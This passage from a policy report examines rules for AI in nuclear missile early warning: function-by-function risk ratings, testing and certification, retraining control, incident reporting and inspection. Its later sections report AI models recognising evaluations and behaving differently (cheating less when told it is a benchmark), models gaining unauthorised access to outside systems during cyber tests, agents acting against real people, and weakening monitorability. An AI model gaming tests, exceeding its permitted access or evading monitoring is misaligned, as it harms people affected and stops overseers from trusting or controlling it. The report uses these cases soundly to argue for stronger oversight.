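| Command assessment and briefing of the leader | Western promise on "informing" | What a person must check, and whether a language model may write the summary |

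The largest gap is in the processing of satellite and radar data, where learned models are also most likely to be in use already if SciTec's description of the new American ground system is accurate. The general security and assessment rules apply to this processing, but no public rule requires a person to review what the software rejects or requires satellite and radar data to stay separate after they reach the ground.

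Classified rules may fill some of these gaps. STRATCOM's instruction on missile warning already contained detailed requirements in 2011, including the two-action release procedure, but outsiders could not read any of it until 2018. The United States also has technical certification rules for nuclear command equipment. Other nuclear-armed states presumably have internal procedures too, so the lack of a public rule does not mean crews are unconstrained.

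However, a commander can waive or rewrite a secret internal procedure without public debate, and the procedure cannot reassure an opponent that does not know about it. Legislators with security clearances can ask to see such rules, but only if they know what to ask for.

Congress has shown that it can write a public rule about warning without revealing how the sensors work. Under Section 171a of Title 10, the permanent code of military law, the Pentagon must notify Congress and then wait a year before spending money on any change to command and warning systems that would give national leaders less notice of a strategic missile attack. A change that made false alarms more likely without reducing that notice would not trigger this requirement.

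## Which uses to forbid, restrict or allow

Nuclear-armed states broadly agree that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that these states have not defined which actions a person must perform. A single rule for all of early warning would work badly, because software that monitors a satellite's temperature is far less dangerous than software that puts bombers on alert.

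The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommends identifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. The paper summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington.

### Five criteria

The sensitivity of a function depends on:

- Reach: how directly the output can lead to a launch decision. A fault report to an engineer has little reach, while a message to the President has a lot.
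- Time: how long people have to find and correct a mistake before anyone acts on it.
- Separate check: whether people can compare the output with evidence that has not passed through the same software.
- Real tests: whether developers can try the software on actual events of the kind it is supposed to recognise.
- Deception: how easily an opponent can manipulate the data that the software receives.

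These criteria overlap with a list by Lin, who considers AI less risky in a nuclear setting if the stakes are low, companies already use something similar, and people have time to review the output and can check it against a clear truth. Lin also considers the risk lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI and people can limit the damage when it fails. The list does not include deception, which matters a great deal in early warning and makes commercial experience less useful. Civilian satellites use similar methods to look for wildfires, but their developers do not have to worry about an enemy trying to fool the system.

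Lin's conditions have no common scale, so he advises policymakers to look at how many of them a use meets. This is sensible for most uses, but a use can meet many conditions and still have a fault serious enough to rule it out. For example, software might raise the readiness of American ICBMs whenever it detected several plumes. Developers could test much of it on real launches, and ICBM plumes are hard to fake, but one error could put two countries on alert before anyone had looked at the evidence.

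Governments should therefore forbid a function if its output changes nuclear forces or reaches the national leader before a person has compared it with separate evidence, however well the function does on the other criteria. They should restrict functions that can hide, merge or reword evidence that people will need later. They can allow functions whose mistakes leave that evidence intact.

### How eleven functions compare

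The ratings in this table are original analysis and do not come from any government or institute. "High" always means more dangerous, so a high rating for testing means that developers have few or no real events to test on.

| Function | Reach | Time pressure | Lack of a separate check | Lack of real tests | Risk of deception | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health monitoring | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Allow |
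| Background removal | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Allow |
| Search for harmless explanations | Medium | High | Low | Low | Medium | Allow |
| Track filtering | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Restrict |
| Missile typing | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Restrict |
| Attack forecasting | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Restrict |
| Fusion of several sources | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Restrict |
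| Confidence rating | High | High | High | High | Medium | Restrict |
| Written summaries for leaders | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Restrict |
| Automatic release of attack warnings | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Forbid |
| Automatic changes of force readiness | High | High | High | High | High | Forbid |

Sensor health monitoring is the easiest use to classify. Sensors develop faults in routine operation, so developers have plenty of real examples, and engineers can test a suspect sensor directly. A mistake usually wastes only the engineers' time. Background removal affects every later step, but crews can test it on the launches that happen every month and can go back to the original image if the satellite sends it down.

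Software that searches for harmless explanations for a warning compares the track with known satellites, the position of the Sun and announced launches. It has to work fast, but an operator can check each suggestion against the satellite catalogue or launch notice. It should be allowed as long as it cannot cancel a warning, so that the warning stays in place if a suggestion is wrong.

Track filtering and missile typing are riskier because an error can hide a launch or send the report to the wrong service. Developers can test both on familiar missiles but not on missiles that nobody has seen. Typing also can't establish whether the warhead is nuclear, because no sensor can detect that.

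Attack forecasting gives people days to correct a mistake. But nobody can test it on real nuclear attacks, and an opponent can hide preparations or stage false ones. Lin considers using AI to judge intent inherently risky because there is no clear truth to check its judgements against.

Fusion and confidence rating are more sensitive than filtering because they combine evidence that commanders would otherwise compare. Agahi adds that deciding whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military understanding that AI may lack. Written summaries are easier to test because people can compare them with the original reports, but a general may not have time to do so during an attack.

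Sensor fusion is the hardest function to classify. Restricting it makes more sense than forbidding it, because the danger depends largely on what the program shows crews. A program that shows each sensor's result and flags contradictions could help crews find false alarms, but there is a good case for forbidding one that shows only its conclusion.

### Uses to forbid

Suppose that, during a crisis, satellite software reports that three missiles launched from a submarine in the Atlantic are about twelve minutes from their targets. The first rule would forbid any automated output from raising the alert level of nuclear forces, or starting any step towards a launch, until an officer has compared it with separate evidence.

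Under this rule, the software could not order bomber crews to their aircraft. An officer would first call the satellite ground station, where an operator would look at the original images. If the operator found three plumes, the officer could have the crews start their engines, which is easy to reverse. The images would not be enough to justify a launch, because the satellite itself could be faulty.

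The call might take a minute, and bombers at a base near the coast might need that minute to escape. But in November 1979, officers found the contradictions in a false alarm in less than a minute, so even a quick check can expose an error.

The rule should cover all automated output, not only AI. In June 1980, a suspected chip fault made warning displays show false missiles, and bomber crews twice started their engines. A ban limited to machine-learning models would not have covered that failure.

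Second, no software should send a warning of nuclear attack to a national leader, or to the forces that would respond, until a person releases it. The software could still copy the three tracks to other warning centres, labelled as unreviewed, so that one absent or mistaken operator could not suppress a real warning. In 1983 the Soviet system sent its alert to the general staff automatically. Under this rule, it could have sent a labelled copy to another Soviet warning centre, but not to anyone who could put missiles on alert.

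Alarms that tell troops to take shelter should be exempt, but only until the regional report enters the strategic warning system.

Third, no learned model should delete data about a possible launch or keep it from the crew. If the false-track filter rejected one of the three missiles, its track would move to a second list that operators could open at any time. An operator who had just confirmed the other two would have good reason to check that list.

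The extra work seems manageable in normal times. If the Space Force's filter removed 80 per cent of about 6,500 events a month, roughly seven an hour would go to the second list. One person could review them, although perhaps not during a large attack.

### Uses to restrict

The most important restriction is to keep learned models out of at least one of the channels that confirm an attack, all the way from the sensor to the commander's display. In the submarine example, the satellite channel could use AI if the radar channel used only rule-based software. Radar might then confirm the missiles six or seven minutes after launch, and the commander would know that the same AI mistake could not have produced both reports.

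The radar crew could use the satellite alert to decide where to look. But the alert should not lead the radar software to accept a weaker echo than usual, because the radar's result would then depend partly on the satellite's. If the new American satellite software uses AI throughout, as SciTec says, the radar channel is probably the one to keep free of AI.

This restriction could mean giving up a learned model that finds warheads better than the old radar software does. A military could avoid most of that loss by running both on the same radar data and displaying the results separately. Where no radar covers the missile's path, crews could check the AI by running older software on the satellite data. That might expose an AI error but not a sensor error, so they should still report the warning as unconfirmed. Rule-based software can also fail, so militaries would still need to test how often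 the two channels are wrong together.

A model also should not set or change the NORAD commander's statement of high or low confidence, because that statement has a fixed meaning that a model's score lacks. In the example, before the radar could detect anything, the display would show "three launches, satellite only" rather than "97 per cent". When the display gives a missile's type, it should allow "unknown" as an answer and always include a reminder that the sensors cannot identify the warhead.

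Rules should allow forecasts of attack to be used to direct analysts and satellites to look for more evidence, but not to raise an alert or change how the warning software scores a plume. If a forecast that morning had put the chance of war at 15 per cent, the commander in the example could know about it, but the missile detector should not use that figure.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, is more positive about combining intelligence with sensor data. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, he suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence about an adversary's readiness and submarine patrols to the assessment of a possible attack. Commanders need this context, but it would be safer to show it beside the sensor results than to merge them, so that commanders do not count the same intelligence twice.

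Language models could help translate and organise intelligence reports for leaders if each summary were labelled and linked to the originals. The number of missiles, the sensors that detected them and the confidence level should come directly from the warning centre, in fields the model cannot edit. Once missiles are in flight, a short fixed form would be enough, leaving little reason to use a language model.

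Such a rule would have applied to the mistaken report about the Chinese ship in spring 2026. If the report had carried a label and presented the intercepts and the open-source material in separate sections, commanders would have known that a chatbot had interpreted both. They might still have sent the aircraft, but they would have known what to check first.

### Keeping allowed uses within their limits

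An allowed tool can become dangerous when its use changes. For example, a model might correctly identify faulty sensors for two years, after which engineers let it exclude those sensors' data automatically. The model would be the same, but it could now suppress a warning, which would make it a filter.

The Federation of American Scientists uses the term "function creep" for a support tool's move to a riskier function. It suggests "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before any such move. For example, a firebreak would bar a commander from switching the Defense Innovation Unit's planned alert software from analyst review to full automation in a crisis without approval for the new use.

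Monitoring should also cover errors that did no harm. If a program that suggests harmless explanations keeps mistaking test missiles for satellites, operators may start to ignore it or, worse, believe it. Crews should record each suggestion and what the object turned out to be.

This approach resembles the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses but does not apply to military systems. Su and colleagues suggest that governments could adopt the same principle for nuclear systems, even where the details are classified.

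### How to define AI in a rule

A broad definition of AI could cover software that militaries have used since the 1950s, while a narrow one would leave out many of the tools that matter. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an earlier SIPRI paper, note that states have no agreed vocabulary and that limits based on technical features could soon be out of date. A size limit would be especially unsuitable here, because a missile detector as tiny as the wildfire detectors described earlier could still miss an attack.

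The origin of the software is also an unreliable test. The same SIPRI paper describes how the Chinese military adapted a publicly available language model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis. A rule limited to AI built for military use might not have covered the original model, even though it provided most of the adapted system's capability.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition based on how a system behaves. Its rules would apply to systems that contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force and need machine learning to work, if relying on machine learning creates particular risks, such as failure in unfamiliar conditions. The paper criticises an influential definition that covers only systems able to expand their own capabilities beyond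 human expectations, because it excludes most weapons in use.

The proposal addresses autonomous weapons, so a version for early warning would have to cover software that helps to detect, assess or report a nuclear attack. It would also need to drop the requirement that machine learning be necessary for the task. Otherwise a contractor could argue that an AI filter was exempt because the older filter could do the same job.

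A government can avoid much of the problem of defining AI by writing the most important prohibitions without mentioning it. A ban on automatic changes of readiness, for example, can cover all software. Only a few rules, such as the one on the separate channel, need a definition of a learned model. A learned model could be defined as software whose behaviour depends on values set by training on data rather than by rules that people wrote.

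Some components would still be hard to classify. Engineers may choose a single brightness threshold by fitting it to old recordings, which is a very simple kind of learning. It would be reasonable to exempt such a component if they can write down its complete rule and predict its output for any input. An ordinary program written by a language model would not count as a learned model, because it has fixed rules that engineers can inspect, though they would need to do so carefully. In unclear cases, the developer should have to show that the component is exempt.

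Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear-armed states make a general commitment to human control and then add limits for particular systems. The general commitment can stay in place while officials revise the limits. This seems better than trying to write one permanent definition, although every revision gives militaries a chance to weaken the limits.

### Should missile warning use AI at all?

In 2023 a British parliamentary committee called for an international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Because NC3 includes early warning, the ban would cover everything from background removal to written summaries. This would be much simpler than a rule that allows some uses and forbids others, because officials would not have to decide whether a filter was giving advice, and nobody could turn an allowed tool into a forbidden one by changing a setting.

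Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. In a July 2026 speech, the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, he argued that unconstrained use of AI in nuclear operations would make nuclear war more likely. He warned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of important decisions and the plans behind them.

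American commanders tend to regard AI as necessary. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which is responsible for American bombers and ICBMs, said in March 2025 that if the military did not consider AI, "then we're going to lose". According to Trevithick, Neuman thought speed was probably AI's most important benefit, because future systems would produce so much data. General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, had complained of terabytes of data that would "hit the floor" without AI. His successor said in a March 2026 statement, quoted by Kimball, that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission.

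The officers have a good argument about the volume of data, particularly as the number of warning satellites grows. It supports using AI to sort images and tracks, but has little bearing on whether a model should rate confidence or brief the President. Much of what the officers said also concerned other parts of NC3, and Neuman's main example was finding a safe route for orders sent to nuclear forces.

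Neuman accepted that corrupted data could make the output unreliable, and said a person had to be in the loop to make sure the data were right. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, who spoke on the same panel, wanted thorough testing and oversight. Both positions are compatible with strict conditions, and Neuman's seems to require them, because a person can't make sure data are right without something to compare them with.

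Lin and the SIPRI researchers fall between these two positions. Lin wants policymakers to weigh the costs and benefits of each use, and to consider the country's nuclear forces as well as its software. He gives an example of why a general promise to keep a human in the loop is not enough. A warning chain could be automated all the way from the satellites to the recommendation given to the leader and still technically meet that promise.

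Su and colleagues want states to set red lines for the type and extent of AI in nuclear systems and to specify how much human control they require. Unlike Lin's approach, red lines apply even when a military expects large benefits. This is an advantage when using AI could lead to nuclear war and the estimates are very uncertain. But Lin's approach is better for a tool that monitors sensors, because a red line could needlessly ban something useful.

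Strict conditions are a better choice than a complete ban, provided that the few outright prohibitions have no crisis exemption. The SIPRI researchers think governments are unlikely to accept blanket bans on technology that could give them an advantage. A ban would also remove tools that could help crews recognise false alarms. People who prefer a ban may doubt that militaries would respect detailed conditions in a crisis. There is some evidence for this, as STRATCOM's 2011 instruction let site commanders relax the two-action release procedure in a crisis or war.

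### Would a ban preserve worse software?

Long makes a strong objection to keeping AI out of early warning. He accepts that AI could cause a false alarm but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the present semi-automated system. If he is right, a ban could leave a country with older software that raises more false alarms. The faults of 1979 and 1980, which had nothing to do with AI, make this a reasonable worry.

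Existing software is the right comparison, but Long gives no figures to support his conclusion, and public accounts of the Space Force's false-track filter are too incomplete to supply them. Fewer false tracks would also not make up for an AI component that caused both channels to fail together.

A government could also improve its rule-based software rather than keep it unchanged or replace it with AI. After the alarms of 1980, NORAD added a program that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it. Engineers could write a better rule-based filter today, with faster computers and decades more data. If a learned model proves better, the rules above would let a military use it for most tasks and keep the older software in the separate channel. Only the outright prohibitions would apply regardless of performance, and they concern who acts on a warning.

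### What if rivals do not follow?

China and Russia may not accept similar rules. Su and colleagues report that Russia was reluctant to discuss even a shared commitment to human control over nuclear use, and that states that feel weaker may be more willing to accept the risks of AI. American commanders could reasonably ask why they should work under restrictions that their opponents ignore.

Most of the rules would help the United States whatever its rivals did. If Russia used faster AI software in its own warning system, its missiles would still take as long to arrive, so an American crew would have the same time to check an alert. If an American program merged its sensor data badly, the President could receive a false warning, and a similar program in Moscow would only add a second danger. Lin makes a related distinction between the risks from a country's own AI, which it can reduce by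 itself, and the risks from an opponent's.

The objection is stronger for pre-launch detection. If only one side used AI to track mobile launchers, the other might learn of an attack later and have more reason to fear for its own forces. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a stealthy attack could push states to adopt AI faster. This is a good reason to restrict forecasting rather than forbid it, so that analysts can still use AI to look for signs of attack.

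The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a proposal for common rules that builds on the 2024 US-Chinese statement about human control. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have more potential than agreements on other nuclear or AI issues. Lin is much more doubtful, because inspectors could not easily tell what a computer was doing. That is a serious problem for a treaty, but a government can stop its own software from putting bombers on alert without inspecting Russian computers.

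## Testing, certifying and changing the software

If a rule allows track filters, someone still has to decide how reliable a particular filter must be, what evidence would show that it is, and what happens when its supplier changes it. Specialists at a Washington workshop in February 2025 knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging AI in NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

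### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article for the defence outlet War on the Rocks, propose that governments agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch, such as one in 10 million a year. The limit would apply whatever mixture of people, older software and AI a country uses. Saltini and Pan argue that promising to keep a human in the loop gives a false sense of security because it does not hold the risk below any particular level.

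The idea comes from civil nuclear power. Early American rules listed the safety equipment a reactor had to have. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 instead traced how one failure could lead to another and estimated how likely each sequence was. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Under this kind of rule, the regulator sets the result and the operator chooses how to achieve it. The commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device.

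The proposed launch limit is only ten times stricter than the benchmark for a single reactor, although a nuclear war would be far worse than a reactor accident. If all nine nuclear-armed states exactly met this limit, their combined annual chance of an accidental launch would be about one in 1.1 million.

To apply the limit, a regulator would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Risks from different starting faults add up, so each link of the warning chain would get a share of the total. With five links and equal shares, false warnings that begin in satellite processing could cause no more than one accidental launch in 50 million years. Along a single path through the tree, the probabilities multiply:

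launches per year = false warnings per year × chance that radar repeats the error × chance that commanders accept it × chance that the leader launches

The table works through this path with three sets of illustrative values.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attack warnings from satellite software, per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that radar repeats the error | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
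| Chance that commanders accept it | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the leader launches | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Accidental launches | 1 in 17 million years | 1 in 20,000 years | 1 in 40 years |

The radar values come from the earlier worked example, without and with a shared AI component. The 0.006 is the share of possible threats that NORAD took to a threat assessment conference between 1977 and 1983. Commanders would probably accept far more false warnings once radar had repeated the mistake, so the other columns use 0.5. No data exist on how often a leader would launch. The results differ by a factor of about 400,000, and even the lowest is three times the satellite link's share.

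Saltini and Pan anticipate this objection and accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own. They also note that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, which is one reason reactor regulators still require layers of backup equipment. This limitation matters in early warning, where many of the possible failures involve people.

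The existing system would probably exceed the limit. The lowest figure in Barrett and colleagues' range for the risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia was 0.02 per cent a year, about 1,000 times the combined limit for the two countries. A country could also meet the limit by switching off its warning system, so a regulator would need a second limit on missed attacks.

The limit is therefore a poor threshold for approving a design, but an event tree is a good way to compare two designs. If the leader would respond to a warning in the same way under both, the unknown probability that the leader launches cancels out. In the example, sharing an AI component between satellite and radar makes an accidental launch about 100 times more likely, whatever that probability is. Governments should also keep the outright prohibitions, since a supplier can't use a favourable estimate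 to get around them.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Testers can measure the error rate of the software itself, within limits. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 3/*n* rule used earlier, which has 95 per cent confidence, comes from setting this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

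Testers therefore need about three million trials without a false alarm to show that the software raises fewer than one per million events. According to Hayes, a quiet shift at Buckley involves up to 20 missiles, or about 60 a day if there are three shifts. At that rate, it would take roughly 137 years to observe three million launches. If the software raised one false alarm during testing, the testers would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

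The answer also depends on what counts as an event. The Space Force counts 6,500 potential missile events a month, nearly all of them false, and at that rate it would take 38 years to reach three million. Only real launches count towards the miss rate. Showing that this rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 real launches, or 50 days at 60 launches a day, but about 45 years at the five or six real events a month implied by the Space Force's figures. A regulator would have to define what counts as an event before a supplier could claim to have passed.

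The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Two hundred missiles fired on one night under the same clouds are closer to one trial than to 200. It also assumes that the software stays the same. If the supplier retrained it every year, each version would process about 21,900 launches, and even a perfect record would support only the claim that its error rate is below one in 7,300.

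In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could test life-critical flight software for long enough to prove the very low failure rates that aircraft need. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software. Missile-warning software would need both testing and this kind of review.

### What replay, simulation and stress tests can add

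Testers can get more trials by replaying recorded sensor data, running years of archived images with real glare and sensor faults through a model in days. To measure shared failure, they can run the satellite and radar software on recordings from the same periods and count how often both are wrong. If the radar software repeated none of 3,000 satellite false alarms, that would support a rate of shared false alarms below one in 1,000 satellite false alarms. But this comparison only works where radar covered the area at the time, and the archive contains no nuclear attack.

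Testers should keep some recordings away from the developers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning can fit a model too closely to the setting where developers validate it. A weapon trained on many landscapes, including tropical ones, but tested only in temperate Europe may then do badly in the tropics. In missile warning, tests that used mostly launches from a few land ranges could lead developers to sacrifice accuracy over the ocean, where submarines launch their missiles.

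Simulation can supply events that recordings lack, such as a launch of 300 missiles at once or a missile type that nobody has yet flown. But a million simulated attacks support a 3/*n* claim only about the simulator. Testers can get some evidence that the simulator matches reality by checking whether it correctly predicts the sensor data from new test launches, but they can't do this for a mass attack.

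In stress tests, testers deliberately create bad conditions. They might cut off a radar, shift a clock by two seconds, or replace zeros with twos in a message, as the suspect chip did in 1980. They could build a standard set of tests from past false alarms, including sunlight on clouds, a falling rocket body and an exercise scenario on a live display. Because the testers choose the faults, the results would not establish a failure rate, but a failed test could be enough to reject the software. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends including human operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure in such tests.

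### From stated purpose to withdrawal

Certification would put these tests in a fixed order. Suppose a company offers a filter that moves doubtful satellite tracks to a second list.

The company would begin by stating the filter's purpose, including which satellites and missile types it covers and what it must not be used for. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly suggests that authorities ask what decision a system may influence and what it should not be used for. This is also the time to ask whether a better set of ordinary rules would be enough. The 2025 workshop report recommended that, before adopting AI, decision-makers compare it with simpler upgrades and changes in doctrine.

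Reviewers would then check who labelled the tracks in the training data, and which missiles, seasons and regions are missing. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction already names an office that certifies satellite data for regional and strategic warning. That certification covers only the data arriving from the sensor, but EASA notes that a learned model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

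Laboratory tests come next, with pass marks fixed before anyone sees the results. A separate team would then try to make the filter fail. It might design a decoy plume, tamper with a copy of the training data, or look for a kind of launch that the filter always puts on the second list. This team should have full access to the filter but not report to the manager who wants it delivered. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find that current military certification was built for conventional systems and leaves it largely unclear what to measure for AI.

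The filter would then run beside the old software on live data, with its results recorded but hidden from the crews. Reviewers would investigate every disagreement. The trial should last at least a year, because the angle of sunlight changes with the seasons. At 6,500 events a month, a year without an error would support an error rate below one in 26,000.

The American system can already run two ground sites at once, one as prime and the other as backup, and according to Hayes this was common during planned transfers. Using the backup site for trials would be risky, though, because both sites can release warnings and the country would lose a proven backup. A third set of equipment with no outgoing connection would be safer.

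Approval should at first cover only certain satellites, regions and missile types, and should expire on a fixed date. STRATCOM's status reports could be used to enforce those limits. In them, each part of the regional warning system receives the worst of its three grades, for sensors, processors and communications. If the filter were working outside its approved conditions, the processor grade could drop automatically to alert commanders.

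Monitoring would continue after approval. STRATCOM judges regional warning by ten measures of effectiveness. It redacted the list, but Hayes's examples all concern time, such as how long a message takes to reach its users. A filter would also need measures of error, including how many real launches it put on the second list. In the regional system, crews must immediately report any loss of capability likely to last more than two minutes. This rule would catch a crash, but a learned model can keep producing results while its accuracy falls. Staff could detect such a decline by running a set of known recordings through a disconnected copy of the model every day.

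The certificate should also state what would lead to the filter's withdrawal, such as one real launch on the second list that nobody can explain. Crews can return to the older software only if someone has maintained it and they still practise using it. If the computers or data lines fail, STRATCOM's last resort is for sensor sites to read their data to the warning centre by voice.

Aviation's rules for learned software are unfinished. EASA published draft specifications in November 2025, and *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement reposted by Avionics and Testing Innovations, promised a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. One of EASA's principles would suit missile warning well. A tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on it without that check, it needs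 qualification in proportion to the risk. A program that suggests harmless explanations for a warning could therefore be easier to approve than the filter. Airlines also fly every day and most flaws appear in ordinary use, which gives aviation regulators an advantage that a warning regulator would lack.

### Why retraining should reopen approval

Configuration control means nobody changes any part of an approved system without review and renewed approval. In the 2011 American system, a single office kept "strict control" of designs and procedures, partly through configuration control boards. Engineers can show a board which lines of an ordinary program they have changed, whereas retraining a model can change every value in it.

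Suppose the old and new versions of a filter are each 99 per cent accurate on the same 100,000 tracks. Each makes 1,000 errors, but the errors may be on entirely different tracks. A board that compared only the totals would see no change, while crews who knew the old version's weaknesses would face new ones.

The approved configuration should include the model's trained values, its training data and labels, its thresholds, and the software that prepares the images. After a change to any of these, the model should repeat laboratory testing and then parallel running. Using the model for a new purpose should restart the whole process. The model should not keep learning from live data, because it would change without review.

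Slow approval carries a risk, because a model that was not trained on a new missile may reject it. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get advance approval for a defined set of updates. A similar plan could cover adding a missile type to the filter, provided that the old version kept running and crews saw any track that either version classified as real.

Contracts with suppliers should let the military run a fixed copy of the model on its own equipment, because a company that hosts the model could change it overnight. They should also give the military everything it needs to rebuild the model in case the supplier closes or is sold.

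Regulators also need a register of which products share a base model or training data, to guard against shared failures. Keeping one would be difficult in the United States. Hays writes that too many responsibilities for NC3 are still divided among organisations, even though STRATCOM formally leads it.

### Language models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In pre-release testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a recent model often considered that it might be under evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model may also recognise a test without disclosing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified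 evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

There is some evidence that telling an AI model it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial task.

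*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test also appeared to shape a choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. It criticises the company for saying little about how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed.

A language model could easily recognise missile-warning drills. Under the 2011 instruction, crews could begin a voice report in a drill by repeating the word "exercise" three times. A model that summarised such reports might keep every caveat in a drill and drop some in a real crisis. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility makes a good record in drills weak evidence of how the model would perform in a crisis.

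Testers could give a disconnected copy of the model the same reports with and without the "exercise" label and compare the summaries it writes. Removing the label from drills on live equipment would be reckless, because in November 1979 test data on NORAD's computers was mistaken for a real Soviet attack. Running the model alongside the existing system would also help, because it would receive real reports, though these would describe routine events and not an attack. The risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently mostly concerns models that might write summaries for commanders, since a small track classifier cannot reason about whether it is being tested.

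### Reporting incidents

Crews will find errors that testing missed. They should report false alarms and missed launches, as well as cases where an operator overruled the software, two programs disagreed, or someone noticed an unapproved change. The 2011 instruction already requires some of this reporting: regional crews must explain in their daily situation reports what caused any known misidentification of a missile's type.

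Investigators need complete records, because the organisation involved may not find everything itself. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts, which included a fourth incident, while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. This is a good argument for letting inspectors of missile-warning software search the raw logs, including every track the software rejected, instead of relying on a summary from the unit or the supplier.

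Use of the software should also stop after a serious incident until someone understands the cause. AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents in its tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its work around the start of October. A country can't pause missile warning for two months, which is another reason to keep the older software ready.

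Operators also need to be able to report mistakes without harming their careers. American pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences. Warning crews could report to a similar office outside their own command. That office could also supply the incident repository that the Senate committee has proposed. The government could publish yearly totals without revealing how the sensors work, much as NORAD released its conference figures to Marsh.

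### Who could inspect a secret system?

An inspector within the defence ministry would have the easiest access to classified software and could follow a project from its first design. Britain already has an internal regulator for the safety of its military nuclear programme. However, the inspector would not be fully independent, because they would work for the same minister as the commanders who want the software. A fixed term, a separate budget and the power to refuse approval would help protect the inspector's independence.

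The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo relies entirely on officials of this kind. It proposes a common framework for assessing AI risk, to be written by STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the framework. The memo also recommends that this office and DARPA join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the defence and energy departments jointly oversee the arsenal.

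The framework would cover invented output, automation bias and attacks on the software, and fill a gap. But the memo sets no pass mark, and STRATCOM would help write the test, run it and use the systems that passed. Federation of American Scientists experts are right to want STRATCOM's operational knowledge in the process, but another office should make the final decision.

Outside experts with security clearances would have less reason to please the commanders, but their value depends on what they can see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an outside review by METR. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their work, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version of the report led METR to think that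 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel on missile warning should have access to the software and logs as well as reports about them.

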